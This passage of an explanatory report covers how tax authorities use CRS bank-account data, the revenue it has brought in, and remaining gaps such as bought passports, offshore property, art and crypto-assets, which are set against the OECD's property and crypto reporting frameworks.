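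The second problem could be large. In 2025, Observatory researchers examined CRS totals from 16 countries, which accounted for about 30 per cent of the wealth reported in 2022. Entities held only 3 per cent of the accounts but 48 per cent of the money. About half of the entities' money belonged to active companies, and banks do not have to name the owners of such companies. Much of it may be the ordinary cash of working businesses, but tax authorities cannot check this from the reports.

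The raw CRS totals cannot settle the question either. The 12.6 trillion euros reported in 2022 was roughly 13 per cent of world GDP, far more than the Observatory's figure for all offshore wealth. The total includes active companies' money and accounts in countries that are not havens, and it counts some joint accounts more than once. The OECD does not publish where the reported money is held or how much of it belongs to individuals. Parrinello recommends that it publish the locations first, which would let outside researchers compare the reported amounts with their own estimates for each haven.

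## What do tax administrations do with the data?

After France downloads the file on its residents' accounts in Singapore, its officials still have to match Ms Moreau's record to her tax file, compare it with her return and decide whether any difference is worth pursuing before they can collect any extra tax. Many records drop out during these steps, and the European Court of Auditors' *Exchanging tax information in the EU* (2021) shows where. The Court, which is the EU's external auditor, visited Cyprus, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain and covered the years 2014 to 2019, but for confidentiality it rarely says which state did what.

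### Finding the taxpayer

After decrypting the file, the authority compares each record with its register of taxpayers. If the record contains Ms Moreau's French taxpayer number, one search should find her. Otherwise the software tries combinations of name, address and date of birth. Three of the five states also accepted approximate matches, so a record with a misspelt street could still be matched, and two had staff match some records by hand. Looser matching links more records to a taxpayer but makes wrong matches more likely. If the bank in Singapore had left out the number and the date of birth, the authority could send a letter about the account to a different Ms Moreau in Nantes.

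The five states matched between 70 and 95 per cent of the account records they received, although one had not yet analysed its data for 2016. The states with the highest rates did a lot of manual work, but two others matched a large share of records without it. In Latin America, the average rate for automatic matching rose from 20 per cent in 2017 to 77 per cent in 2024, according to the OECD's *Tax Transparency in Latin America 2025* (2025). Only one country reported a rate for 2017, so that figure is a poor baseline. In 2024 the rates ranged from 55 to 97 per cent. These figures do not measure how many matches were correct.

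None of the five EU states did anything further with the records it could not match. Some of those records probably concerned people who had moved away or had never needed to file a return. But the record of an account holder who gave the bank an invented taxpayer number would also go unmatched, so an authority that ignores unmatched records may miss some of its best leads. The European Court of Auditors asked the states to start analysing unmatched records by the end of 2022.

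Many of the problems with the data start with the banks that report it. Only 70 per cent of the individuals' accounts that EU states reported to one another included a taxpayer number, and 73 per cent of those held by companies and other entities included a registration number. This was still far better than the older EU exchange of data on income such as wages and property income, in which 2 per cent of taxpayers were listed with a number from their home state. Only one of the five states checked the quality of its banks' data. Four kept no register of the institutions that had to report, so they could not easily tell whether one had failed to, and none had ever imposed a penalty. The only feedback that receiving authorities gave each year was their matching rate, so a sender could learn that France had failed to match a fifth of its records but not why.

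One remedy is to check taxpayer numbers before the report leaves the country. CIAT, an association of tax administrations, describes its own project of this kind in *Latin American countries are making progress on tax transparency*. The project would let countries validate the numbers or compare them with other details about the taxpayer. The optional confirmation service in the amended CRS has a similar purpose.

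Even the regional totals show signs of poor data. The value of the foreign accounts reported to Latin American authorities rose from 424 billion euros in 2023 to 986 billion in 2024, then fell to 463 billion in 2025, according to the OECD's *Steady progress on tax transparency increasingly translates into domestic revenue rewards* (2026). The number of accounts rose throughout. Latin Americans are unlikely to have moved half a trillion euros abroad and brought it back within two years. A few balances entered in the wrong currency could produce such a jump, as could a change in how countries counted.

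### From a balance to unpaid tax

Once the authority has identified Ms Moreau, it compares the record with her tax return. The 40,000 euros of interest should appear there as foreign income, and if it doesn't, she probably owes tax. The balance is harder to interpret, because a million euros in Singapore might be undeclared earnings, an inheritance or the proceeds from selling a flat, and a joint owner may hold half of it. The British tax year also ends on 5 April, while CRS reports cover calendar years, so even an honest British saver's return will rarely match the bank's figure exactly.

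In Costa Rica, CRS data for 2022 showed that a local property company had almost 10 million euros in foreign accounts, which officials thought high for such a business. The company explained that the money came from a bank loan and from customers buying its properties. Because a loan is not income and only part of a customer's payment is profit, the balance did not show how much the company had earned. But the officials had learned that buyers of Costa Rican property were paying into an account abroad, and they suspected the company of issuing invoices for less than the real price, or none at all. They referred the case for a full audit, which they expected to bring in almost 1 million euros.

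Countries that tax wealth can use the balance more directly. Argentina taxes personal property, and its tax agency uses software to compare CRS balances with those taxpayers declared. If the difference and the likely tax exceed set thresholds, the agency considers an audit. In 2024 it found someone who had declared their foreign accounts for 2018 but apparently understated the balances. The taxpayer admitted owning the accounts but produced no documents, so the agency requested information from the country that had reported the accounts. The reply confirmed the higher balances, and the agency assessed more than 320,000 euros in additional tax, six years after the tax period.

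The Argentine case also shows how automatic exchange has changed exchange on request. An authority used to need some domestic evidence of a hidden account before it could ask about it, and a CRS report now provides that lead. Nine Latin American countries sent 304 requests in 2018, of which 11 arose from CRS data. In 2024 they sent 987, of which 320 did, and in Colombia the share was 79 per cent. Once an authority knows from the CRS report that an account exists, it can use a request to seek the contracts, transfers and ownership records it needs to prove a case.

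### A letter, an audit or nothing

An authority cannot audit everyone whose record and return disagree. The state loses about 1,370 euros a year in tax on an undeclared account of average size, about 76,000 euros, compared with 18,000 euros on the million-euro account at the same interest and tax rates. An audit may cost more than the smaller sum. A risk score ranks cases by the likely tax and the strength of the evidence, so inspectors can concentrate on the large cases and the authority can send letters to the other account holders.

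Two of the five EU states had a structured way of analysing the risks in the data they received. In a third, regional and local offices used their own methods. The other two had not analysed the risks in any of the data they had received for 2015 to 2018, even though a joint EU project had written a guide on how to do so in 2015 and 2016.

Letters cost little to send, but the results have been uneven. One of the five states told taxpayers that it had information about their foreign income and asked them to fill in the corresponding part of the return. Another highlighted the relevant boxes on the form without entering any amounts. Both believed that this made people declare more. A third approach, writing to selected taxpayers about the account data received for 2015 and 2017, worked less well because few of them replied.

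These are the administrations' own impressions. In the Danish audit experiment, randomly assigned letters threatening an audit increased self-reported income, which is firmer evidence that letters can work. Foreign interest is self-reported unless a foreign bank reports it. A letter that mentions a specific account should have a stronger effect than a general threat, but the Danish experiment did not test this, and the effect would depend on the taxpayer believing that the authority will follow up.

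The state whose letters drew few replies had more success with voluntary disclosure. It invited people to declare foreign income for the same two years without a penalty for late payment, and many did, bringing in significant additional tax. Such programmes give evaders better terms than they would get after an audit, and people may delay declaring if they expect another programme later. But the authority receives a completed declaration without having to prove anything, and it can process the data poorly as long as account holders think it does so well. A programme is therefore most attractive to a government shortly before its first reports arrive, when account holders know that their bank will report them but not how well the authority will use the report.

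Audits take more work than letters or amnesties, but they can reach people who ignore both. One EU state used a central analysis to select high-risk taxpayers and assessed large amounts of additional tax in an extensive campaign. Of ten Latin American countries that exchange CRS data, nine reported in a survey that they used it in audits in 2024, up from seven the year before. Seven used it to assess risk, and four used it to notify taxpayers. The survey counts countries, so a country that opened a handful of audits counts the same as one that compares every record.

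To see what happened to individual records, the European Court of Auditors traced 75 account reports, 15 in each state:

| Stage | Records |
|---|---|
| Received | 75 |
| Matched to a taxpayer | 55 |
| Shown to have been used in a return, an assessment or an audit | 32 |
| Local tax office reported back on the use | 6 |

The auditors chose the records by risk, so the proportions may not hold for all the data, and the records date from the first years of exchange. Some records with no evidence of use may also have been used. Still, the states did much better with information they had requested. The auditors examined 50 replies to requests and found most relevant and timely enough to be useful. Unlike automatic reports, which nobody in particular is waiting for, these replies go to an inspector who already has a case open and is waiting for the answer.

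### What the 135 billion euros include

The Global Forum's main evidence that the data are worth collecting is a running total of additional revenue, which had reached at least 135 billion euros by 2024, including 48 billion in developing countries (OECD, 2026). The total includes tax, interest and penalties that members have identified through any type of information exchange, as well as through disclosure programmes and offshore investigations. The OECD's 2025 peer review describes the same sum as raised since governments committed to automatic exchange, but the count starts in 2009, five years before the CRS existed, and authorities may lose some of the identified revenue on appeal or fail to collect it.

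Most of the money came early. The total was already 102 billion euros in 2019, according to IFC Review's *International community on track against tax evasion according to OECD* (2020), when most participants had been exchanging for a year or two and had barely begun to use the reports. The regional reports divide the revenue into two categories, shown here in billions of euros:

| Members and period | Requests and offshore investigations | Automatic exchange and related disclosure programmes |
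|---|---|---|
| All members, 2009–2023 | 35 | 96 |
| Latin America, 2009–2024 | 4.9 | 23.5 |
| Latin America, 2024 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Asia, 2023 | 1.5 | 0.28 |
| Asia, 2024 | 1.7 | 0.2 |

The Asian figures come from AIA's *Global Forum Members Raise £18.3bn in Extra Tax Revenue* (2024) and from RegFollower.

The second category combines tax found using CRS data with tax that people paid when they came forward themselves, so the 96 billion is an upper limit for what automatic exchange contributed directly. The true amount is probably far smaller. If Latin American countries had found 0.49 billion euros every year from 2018 to 2024, the total would be about 3.4 billion, a seventh of the 23.5 billion in the table. The rest presumably came from large disclosure programmes in a few years.

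The range is narrower for 2024 alone, when automatic exchange and the related disclosures produced between 0.7 and 2.2 billion euros, from reports on accounts worth almost 13 trillion. Members identified 4 billion euros worldwide that year. Those in Asia and Latin America together attributed about 0.7 billion of it to automatic exchange and disclosure and 1.8 billion to requests and investigations. The other 1.5 billion came from members elsewhere and has no published breakdown, so the upper figure includes all of it.

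This way of counting can understate the revenue from automatic exchange. When a CRS report prompts a request, as in Argentina, the resulting revenue may be counted under requests. Some disclosure was also a response to the CRS, though no tax authority can reliably tell how much.

Latin American and Asian countries both identified slightly less in 2025 than in 2024. Latin American countries identified 576 million euros, for a total of 29 billion since 2009. Asian countries identified 1.6 billion, for a total of 25.7 billion, according to the OECD's *Further advances on tax transparency brought Asian countries EUR 1.6 billion* (2026). The fall could mean that fewer evaders remain or that inspectors found fewer of them, and a single large case can also change a regional total.

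Many governments do not know how much revenue the data bring in. Only 87 members supplied figures for the total up to 2023, and only three of the 15 Latin American members have a regular process for measuring the effect. None of the five EU states had a comprehensive process, and three had never calculated what the exchange cost them. Developing countries reported 70 per cent of the world's additional revenue in 2024. Rich countries have far more offshore wealth to tax, so their share may be low partly because they keep poor records and partly because many ran their disclosure programmes years ago.

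A 2019 study for the European Commission estimated that EU countries lose about 46 billion euros a year in tax on individuals' offshore wealth. At that rate, the 135 billion found worldwide since 2009 would cover less than three years of the EU's losses alone. But the 135 billion can leave out the most lasting gain, which is the tax an owner pays every year after starting to declare interest because the bank now reports it. Unless someone traces the change to the CRS, that money looks like any other income tax.

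## How can wealth still escape reporting?

Better matching and more letters do not help a tax authority find wealth that never appears in its files. Companies that report on their own owners leave some accounts out of those files, as do banks in the United States. If a customer misleads the bank about their tax residence, the report goes to the wrong state. Reports may also stop altogether if the customer uses a deposit to buy a house or a painting.

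### Bought passports and residence permits

Some countries grant citizenship or a residence permit for a donation or investment. Buyers can have lawful reasons, such as easier travel or refuge from political trouble at home. A new passport does not by itself change where they owe tax, but it can make a false self-certification look genuine to a bank.

In an example from the EU Tax Observatory's *The new luxury freeports*, a German resident donates 100,000 dollars to a government agency in the Caribbean state of Dominica, receives a passport without having to live there, and uses it to open a Swiss bank account. If the bank accepts Dominica as the customer's only tax residence, Switzerland has no reason to report the account to Germany, even though the customer still lives in Germany and owes German tax on the interest.

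At that price, the owner of an undeclared million-euro account would save 18,000 euros in tax each year and recover the donation in about five years. With 10 million euros, it would take six months. *Escaping the Exchange of Information* (Langenmayr and Zyska, 2021) reaches a similar result with a theoretical model in which people with high incomes buy citizenship to lower their risk of detection.

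They then looked for signs of this in data on cross-border bank deposits. If a Swiss bank believed the German, it would presumably record a customer from Dominica, and the island's residents would seem to have more money abroad. Langenmayr and Zyska found that deposits in tax havens increase after a country starts selling citizenship. They call this "indirect evidence", and the peer-reviewed version, *Escaping the exchange of information*, is worded just as cautiously. Deposits could also rise because a German really moved to Dominica and stopped owing German tax, or because the programme's income enriched local businesses, which then kept more money abroad.

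Ahrens, Hakelberg and Rixen (2020) listed jurisdictions whose programmes posed a high tax risk. By contrast with the previous study, they found only limited evidence that sophisticated evaders used such programmes, or shell companies and trusts, to get round automatic exchange, according to the International Tax Observatory's *Tax evasion by individuals*. The loophole clearly exists, but these studies do not show how many people use it.

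### Extra questions at the bank

In 2018 the OECD reviewed more than 100 programmes that sell residence or citizenship and published a list of those that posed a high risk to the CRS. A programme was listed if it gave buyers a personal tax rate below 10 per cent on their foreign financial assets and did not require them to spend at least 90 days a year in the country. The first list covered 21 jurisdictions, including Cyprus, Dominica, Malta and the United Arab Emirates.

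A bank must take the list into account when it decides whether to believe a self-certification. If it has doubts about a customer who claims to live in one of these places, the OECD expects it to ask further questions:

- Did you obtain your right of residence through an investment programme?
- Do you have the right to live in any other country?
- Did you spend more than 90 days in another country last year?
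- Where did you file an income tax return last year?

The German in the example would now have to tell several lies instead of one, and a prosecutor could later use the written answers. The questions also help an honest bank employee who suspects something but has no document that contradicts the customer. But the bank still relies on the customer's word, and a bank that wants the deposit may not press very hard.

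A summary of the Langenmayr and Zyska study, published on the website Austaxpolicy, suggests stronger remedies. Banks could demand documents that support the claimed tax residence, as well as a passport. Countries that sell citizenship could mark the passports or inform the buyer's country of origin. Notification would be the most useful, because a country such as Germany could then check whether its resident had really left. But a country that agreed to notify would lose some customers, so it would probably do so only under outside pressure. In April 2025 the EU Court of Justice went further, on grounds unrelated to tax reporting. It ruled that Malta's sale of citizenship breached EU law, because a member state may not treat EU citizenship as a commodity.

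### Advisers who design the schemes

Wealthy people usually pay advisers to arrange their affairs, and an adviser who sells the same arrangement to many clients is easier to find than the clients are. Some states therefore require advisers to report tax schemes to the authorities. *Indicator deep dive* (Michel, Villanueva and Lorenzo, 2026), an article for the Tax Justice Network, reports that the United States began in 1984 with the promoters of tax shelters. Canada, South Africa and the United Kingdom were also early adopters. They define reportable schemes by "hallmarks", such as a duty on the client to keep the scheme secret or a fee that rises with the tax saved.

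The OECD's model disclosure rules of March 2018 apply this method to the CRS. They cover any arrangement that avoids CRS reporting or is designed or marketed to do so. They also cover opaque offshore structures, in which a company or trust without real business activity hides who owns the assets.

Anyone who designs or markets such a scheme must report it within 30 days of making it available to clients. Lawyers, accountants and others who help set it up must report it within 30 days of providing the service if they could reasonably be expected to know its purpose. If no adviser has to report because the adviser is abroad or bound by professional secrecy, the client must. For example, a Paris firm that advertised Caribbean passports as a way to stop Swiss banks reporting to France would have to tell the French authority about the scheme and the clients who used it. If the firm were in a country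 without such rules, the client would have to report the scheme instead, which few evaders would do.

The OECD rules are only a template, but the EU made its own version compulsory in May 2018 with a directive, DAC6, which also covers many other cross-border tax schemes. Advisers have reported under it since the second half of 2020 or early 2021, depending on the member state, and tax authorities share the reports through a central database.

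Lawyers objected that the directive made them breach their clients' confidence. It let member states exempt lawyers bound by professional secrecy, but an exempt lawyer had to notify any other advisers involved that they now had to report. In December 2022, in a case brought by Flemish bar associations, the Court of Justice struck down this requirement for lawyers, because the notice would reveal that the client had consulted the lawyer and the other advisers already had their own duty to report. In July 2024 the Court upheld the rest of the directive against a further challenge and confined the 2022 protection to lawyers, so other tax advisers cannot rely on it. That September, in a case about a Spanish request for a Luxembourg law firm's files, it held that a lawyer's advice is confidential even when it concerns company or tax law.

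These rulings leave most of the system intact. An accountant or banker who helps with a scheme must still report it, and a lawyer must still tell the client about the client's own duty to report. But if only lawyers have handled a scheme, reporting it may now be left to the client.

In November 2026 Michel and colleagues reported a decline in the mandatory reporting of tax avoidance schemes, using data from an index of countries' laws on corporate tax. According to the Tax Justice Network, the indicator measures whether a country requires taxpayers and advisers to report the schemes they use, not the number of reports. A weaker law does not always affect the CRS. After leaving the EU's tax rules at the end of 2020, the United Kingdom dropped most of the reportable categories but kept the two on CRS avoidance and opaque structures, and in 2023 it replaced them with the OECD's version.

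### From bank accounts to British houses

An owner can also avoid the CRS without lying to a bank, by putting money into a non-financial asset. Property is the obvious choice because it holds its value fairly well and can earn rent. According to *The End of Londongrad* (2025), investigators and journalists often link expensive homes in cities such as London to people suspected of corruption and other crimes. These cases are anecdotal and don't show whether the CRS changed where people put their money.

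Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2022), in *Will we ever be able to track offshore wealth?*, studied official records of more than 143,000 property purchases by foreign companies in England and Wales between 2000 and 2020. Companies from tax havens made over 90 per cent of the purchases. The records name the company and its country but not its owners, so a Jersey company might belong to someone in Lagos or in London.

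Bomare and Le Guern Herry therefore turned to leaks such as the Panama Papers, and to Luxembourg's company register, which identify the owners of many haven companies. People from different countries favoured different havens. UK residents, for instance, made up 53 per cent of the known owners of Jersey companies. The two economists classed a haven as highly exposed to the CRS if more than 75 per cent of the known owners of its companies lived in countries that committed to automatic exchange in 2013 or 2014. Jersey, Guernsey, the Isle of Man and Luxembourg passed this threshold, but the British Virgin Islands, at 62 per cent, and Panama did not.

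From 2000 to mid-2013, companies from the two groups of havens spent similar amounts on British property. After G20 leaders backed automatic exchange in September 2013, spending from the exposed havens jumped while spending from the others did not. The gap widened again after dozens of countries promised in spring 2014 to adopt the CRS. Offshore companies' share of the British market had been growing quickly since 2005, according to the EU Tax Observatory's summary of a study by Johannesen, Miethe and Weishaar, so a comparison group is essential. A general boom in London or a change in British property tax should have affected both groups.

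To put a figure on the shift, Bomare and Le Guern Herry calculated for each quarter:

effect = (E / E₀ − O / O₀) × E₀

E is what companies from the exposed havens spent in that quarter, O is what companies from the other havens spent, and E₀ and O₀ are the same amounts for a quarter just before the change. If both groups spent 1 billion pounds at first and later spent 3 billion and 1.7 billion, the effect would be 1.3 billion. Over the 14 quarters to the end of 2016, the effect totalled between 16 and 19 billion pounds, or 25 to 30 per cent of everything foreign companies spent on property in England and Wales.

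As a check, they searched the leaks for the buyers themselves and found about 3,000 owners, who accounted for 3.8 per cent of the money spent. Residents of G20 countries that adopted the CRS increased their purchases after the G20 announcement. Residents of other early adopters did so only after their own governments committed to it in 2014. This timing makes it much more likely that the CRS was the cause. The largest group of identified buyers lived in the United Kingdom, so some of the "foreign" money belonged to people buying homes in their own country through an offshore company.

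These buyers may not all have been evading tax. The estimated increase was 2.2 million pounds per country per quarter for buyers from high-tax countries and 1.5 million for those from low-tax countries. Only the first figure was statistically significant, but the difference between the two is small compared with the margins of error. Some buyers probably wanted to hide their wealth from a hostile government or a business rival.

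A company that bought a home for more than 500,000 pounds paid a transaction tax of up to 15 per cent, or about 150,000 euros on a million-euro flat. An evader would need more than eight years to save that much in tax on the interest from a million euros. Paying the transaction tax makes more sense if the million was itself undeclared income, on which the owner might owe up to 450,000 euros. An investor could also avoid the transaction tax by buying the company that already owned the flat. Of the 1,838 companies that Bomare and Le Guern Herry identified, 107 seem to have changed hands this way.

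Their worldwide estimate is much rougher. A broker put the United Kingdom's share of cross-border property deals in 2016 at about 20 per cent, so they multiplied the British effect by five and got 82 to 94 billion pounds. They compared this with the roughly 330 billion pounds of financial wealth that they think left tax havens after the 2014 announcement, and concluded that 24 to 27 per cent of it had gone into property. With other estimates of the fall in haven deposits, the share could be as low as 8 per cent. The method also assumes that people hiding money favour London no more than other foreign investors do. A revised version, *Avoiding Transparency through Offshore Real Estate* (Bomare and Le Guern Herry, 2025), again concludes that owners replaced financial assets with property.

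Banks in the first CRS countries started collecting data only in 2016, so people who moved their money out before then left no CRS record. Closing an account today, however, leaves a trace. If Ms Moreau took her million euros out of the Singapore bank and bought a flat, France would still have the record for 2025 and would learn that she had closed the account. An inspector could then ask her where the money went.

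### Undeclared flats in Dubai

The British study measures a shift of money but cannot show whether the owners declared their property. *Who Owns Offshore Real Estate?* (Alstadsæter, Collin and colleagues, 2025) partly shows this for Dubai, using leaked ownership records. Foreigners living outside the United Arab Emirates owned 30 per cent of the city's housing in 2019, worth 68 billion dollars. Residents of India held almost 10 billion of this and residents of the UK 8 billion. The Emirates have no personal income tax, so an owner who doesn't declare the rent at home pays no income tax on it anywhere.

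Norway taxes its residents' worldwide wealth, so they have to declare foreign property every year even if it earns nothing. Norwegian journalists identified 172 residents of Norway who owned property in Dubai. Alstadsæter and colleagues compared this group's holdings with what Norwegian taxpayers had declared, and found that nearly 80 per cent of the properties were missing. Even on the most generous assumptions, owners had declared only 30 to 35 per cent. For Italy and the United Kingdom they relied on figures that journalists had obtained:

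| Owners from | Declared at home | Compared with | Share declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Property in the Emirates, 2019 | Property of the 172 known owners in Dubai | About 20% |
| Italy | Property worth 200 million dollars, 2022 | Estimated 800 million dollars, end of 2021 | About 25% |
| United Kingdom | Rent declared by about 1,900 people, 2021–22 | About 13,000 properties rented out | About 15% |

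The British figure is the weakest because it counts the properties of all British nationals, many of whom may live in Dubai and owe no British tax on the rent. The Norwegian and Italian figures have the opposite bias because the declarations cover all seven emirates but are compared with property in Dubai alone.

Alstadsæter and colleagues estimate that non-resident owners of Dubai property, across all countries, fail to declare 2.7 billion dollars of rent and capital gains a year. The tax lost on this income is much smaller. Ownership is also less concentrated among the very rich than wealth in secretive banks. The richest 0.1 per cent of Norwegians owned only 4 per cent of the Norwegian-held property in Dubai, compared with 77 per cent of the hidden wealth disclosed in a Norwegian tax amnesty.

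None of this shows that the CRS drove people to Dubai. Most of the rise in the foreign share happened before 2011, after the city had opened its market to foreign buyers. The growth since then has several causes. *Foreign investment in the Dubai housing market, 2020-2024* (Alstadsæter, Collin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that holdings by foreigners, including those living in the city, grew by about $23 billion between early 2020 and early 2022. Russian buyers arrived in large numbers after the invasion of Ukraine, and many of them were more worried about sanctions than tax.

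### Art, gold and freeports

Researchers know much less about art and gold. A broker reports a customer's shares in a gold fund, but nobody sends a yearly report on gold bars in a private vault or a painting on a wall. Owners can also keep valuables in a freeport, a warehouse zone where they pay no import duty or value added tax until the goods enter the country. Geneva, Luxembourg and Singapore have well-known freeports for art.

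The closest thing to a measurement is a study of FATCA by De Simone, Lester and Markle, which reported that investment in art and homes increased after the American law took effect. No comparable estimate seems to exist for the CRS, and there is no public total for the value of the goods in freeports or for the share that belongs to tax evaders. Press reports about hidden masterpieces cannot fill that gap, because most of the art in a warehouse may belong to museums, dealers and collectors who have declared it.

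There are reasons to doubt that the amounts rival those in property. A painting earns no interest or rent, and the owner has to pay for storage and insurance. Someone who exchanges a million-euro deposit for a painting gives up 40,000 euros of interest to avoid 18,000 euros of tax. As with property, this makes sense mainly for someone who wants to hide the original million or expects the price to rise. When the owner sells, the money normally goes into a bank account, where the CRS covers it again.

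Since 2020, EU anti-money-laundering law has required art dealers, and freeport operators that store art, to identify their customers in transactions of 10,000 euros or more. They must report suspicious deals, but they do not send tax authorities a yearly list of owners.

### An agreement to exchange property data

Governments have started to close the gap for property. The OECD's fiscal committee approved an agreement in May 2025, according to IMI Daily's *OECD Unveils Global Real Estate Transparency Framework Targeting Cross-Border Property Holdings*. Tax authorities that sign it will send one another information on property once a year. One part of the agreement covers who owns property and who has bought it, and the other covers sales and regular income such as rent, RegFollower reported.

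The agreement is much less demanding than the CRS. It is voluntary, and authorities exchange only "readily available" information, in the form they already hold it, according to the OECD's *International tax compliance policies and best practices*. No estate agent or land registry has to find out where an owner is tax resident. This keeps costs low, but the quality of the data depends on each country's records. If Ms Moreau bought a London flat in her own name and gave her address in Nantes, the British authorities could probably link the flat to France. If another country's land register listed only her company in the British Virgin Islands, France might receive the company's name and nothing about her.

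Twenty-six jurisdictions said in December 2025 that they intended to join the OECD's property initiative (OECD, 2025). They include Brazil, France, Germany, Indonesia, Italy, Korea, South Africa, Spain and the United Kingdom. The British government aims to start by 2029 or 2030, according to RegFollower. The United States is not on the list, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland to sign up to OECD property initiative* (2025). Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are not on it either.

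Those absences matter a great deal because Alstadsæter and colleagues name London ($143 billion), Singapore ($76 billion) and Dubai ($68 billion) as major destinations for foreign-owned housing, and only London is in a country that plans to join. A state without an income tax gains little from learning about its residents' foreign flats, and it may lose buyers by reporting theirs. The Global Forum overcame the same problem with the CRS by pressing every financial centre to take part, but governments have not yet made a similar demand for property. Until they do, the agreement could lead some evaders to buy in Dubai instead of London, much as the Savings Directive led depositors to move money to Panama and Macao.

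### Are asset registers worth the cost?

Bomare and Le Guern Herry want a treaty that covers every kind of asset. As a first step, they propose that each state record the real owners of the companies that buy property. Others have called for a single register of all wealth, including art and gold.

A 2022 law required foreign companies that own British property to name their ultimate owners in a public register. *The End of Londongrad?* finds that purchases by companies from tax havens fell relative to those by other foreign companies after the law was announced. The relative fall remains when the havens that Russians favour are excluded, so sanctions alone do not explain it. There is no strong evidence that buyers switched to suspicious British companies, although some owners have stayed hidden.

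Such a register is fairly cheap, because most countries with a property market already record who holds each title and need to add only the person behind any company that holds one. If home states collected 10 per cent tax on the undeclared income from Dubai property, they would receive 270 million dollars a year. The register would be useful for tax even if only the authorities could see it, and restricting access in this way would avoid the objection on which the Court of Justice struck down public access to company registers in 2022.

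The case for a register of all assets is weaker. Gold bars, for example, have no title deeds, so the state would have to rely on owners to declare them, and the Danish audits found substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. The register would also list valuables alongside home addresses, which burglars could use if they obtained it. Dealers, auction houses and freeport operators could instead report large purchases and stored goods, as banks report accounts. In the EU, they already have to identify many of these customers, so the additional cost should be modest. Private sales between collectors would still go unreported.

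## Can the same method work for crypto-assets?

Crypto-assets such as bitcoin are entries in a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. The owner controls them with a private key, needs no bank to hold or transfer them, and can send them abroad within minutes. In 2023 the OECD published the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF), which applies the method of the CRS to firms that trade these assets for customers. Tax authorities are due to exchange the first reports in 2027.

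### Why the CRS missed them

The CRS covers money and financial assets that customers hold in accounts at financial institutions. According to the OECD, crypto-assets fall outside it in most cases. Even a token that counts as a financial asset, such as a company share issued on a blockchain, can escape reporting if the owner uses a trading platform that is not a financial institution or keeps the token in a "cold wallet", which stores the keys offline.

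Many blockchains are public, so anyone can see that two bitcoin moved from one address to another. But the ledger does not name the owners, and people can create new addresses without identifying themselves. *Ending the Crypto Tax Haven* (Noked, 2025) argues that FATCA and the CRS made crypto more attractive to tax evaders by making other ways of hiding money easier to detect.

The tax due on crypto gains varies with prices. The International Monetary Fund roughly estimated in 2023 that a 20 per cent tax on these gains would have raised about 100 billion dollars worldwide in the boom year of 2021, but would probably average less than 25 billion a year. These estimates cover the tax due and do not measure evasion.

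### Who has to report

Under CARF, firms and individuals must report if they exchange crypto-assets for ordinary money or other crypto-assets on customers' behalf as a business. This covers trading platforms, brokers, dealers and operators of crypto cash machines. It does not cover people who only validate transactions on the ledger, even if they earn money from it, or firms that only sell software or display prices. It also excludes firms that store customers' crypto-assets but never exchange them.

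The OECD chose exchange as the test because firms that exchange crypto-assets can see what the assets are worth. These firms are also expected to identify their customers under anti-money-laundering standards, so they should already have much of the necessary information.

Some platforms are programs that run on a blockchain with no company managing the trades. For these, the duty falls on anyone who has enough control or influence over the platform to carry out the checks and reports, so nobody reports if nobody has that much control or influence.

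A provider must also have a link to a participating state. The framework ranks four links, from strongest to weakest:

1. The provider is tax resident there.
2. It is a company or other entity formed under that state's law, and it has legal personality or must file tax returns there.
3. Its managers run it from there.
4. It has a regular place of business there.

Suppose a trading company is incorporated and tax resident on an island outside the framework, but its directors run it from Paris and it has an office in Milan. It must report to France. If the island joined and became a partner of France, the company could report to the island instead. A provider with two equally strong links, such as tax residence in two states, may choose which state to report to and notify the other. Providers normally report trades made through a branch to the state where the branch is.

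### What the provider checks

Every user has to provide a self-certification, much like someone opening a bank account. Unlike a bank with older accounts, a crypto provider also needs the form from existing users, within 12 months of the rules taking effect. If a new user's form conflicts with other information the provider has, the provider must resolve the conflict before it trades for that user. For companies, the provider follows rules similar to those of the CRS.

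The definition of crypto-assets is broad. It includes stablecoins, which are meant to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar, and unique tokens traded on a marketplace, such as those for digital art. It excludes central bank digital currencies and certain electronic money, which the amended CRS covers. It also excludes tokens that nobody can use for payment or investment, such as loyalty points that work only within one scheme. A provider that is unsure about a token's use must treat the token as reportable.

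A crypto provider reports the year's transactions, totalled by type of asset and type of transaction, rather than a year-end balance as a bank does. It must do this even if it never holds the user's assets and so has no balance to report.

### One user's year of trades

In 2026 Ms Moreau, the saver from Nantes, uses a trading platform in the United Kingdom. Leaving out the platform's fees, she makes the following transactions:

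- In February she buys 2 bitcoin for 120,000 euros.
- In May she buys 1 bitcoin for 70,000 euros.
- In July she sells 1 bitcoin for 80,000 euros.
- In September she exchanges half a bitcoin, worth 40,000 euros, for 10 units of ether, another crypto-asset.
- In November she moves 1 bitcoin, worth 75,000 euros, to a cold wallet at home.

The record that reaches France in 2027 gives her name, address, date of birth, tax residence and taxpayer number, and identifies the platform. It also contains these totals:

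| Type of transaction | Bitcoin | Ether |
|---|---|---|
| Bought with ordinary money | 190,000 euros, 3 units, 2 transactions | None |
| Sold for ordinary money | 80,000 euros, 1 unit, 1 transaction | None |
| Acquired for other crypto-assets | None | 40,000 euros, 10 units, 1 transaction |
| Given up for other crypto-assets | 40,000 euros, 0.5 units, 1 transaction | None |
| Transferred out | 75,000 euros, 1 unit, 1 transaction | None |
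| Transferred to wallets not known to belong to a provider or financial institution | 75,000 euros, 1 unit | None |

The transfer to the cold wallet appears in both of the last two rows, so an inspector must not add them together.

This record is more useful for working out gains than a CRS report on shares because it includes what Ms Moreau paid. She paid an average of 63,333 euros per bitcoin. Under a tax law that deducts the average cost, she made 16,667 euros on the July sale. If the law also taxes exchanges between crypto-assets, she made another 8,333 euros in September. But the calculation works only because she bought all her bitcoin on this platform in the same year. If she had bought it elsewhere, the authority would need other evidence of what it cost.

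The lack of a balance is a serious weakness. If Ms Moreau had bought a million euros of bitcoin in 2024 and left it untouched on the platform throughout 2026, the record for 2026 would not show it. If she had kept the same sum in a Singapore bank account, France would have learned of it every year. The gap matters most to countries that tax wealth, such as Norway, and to any authority trying to find out whether the original million came from undeclared income.

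France also receives no further reports on the bitcoin in the cold wallet. The platform does not report the wallet's address, but it must keep the address for at least five years, and France can obtain it through an ordinary request. An inspector with the address could follow the coin's later movements on the public ledger.

### Who has adopted it

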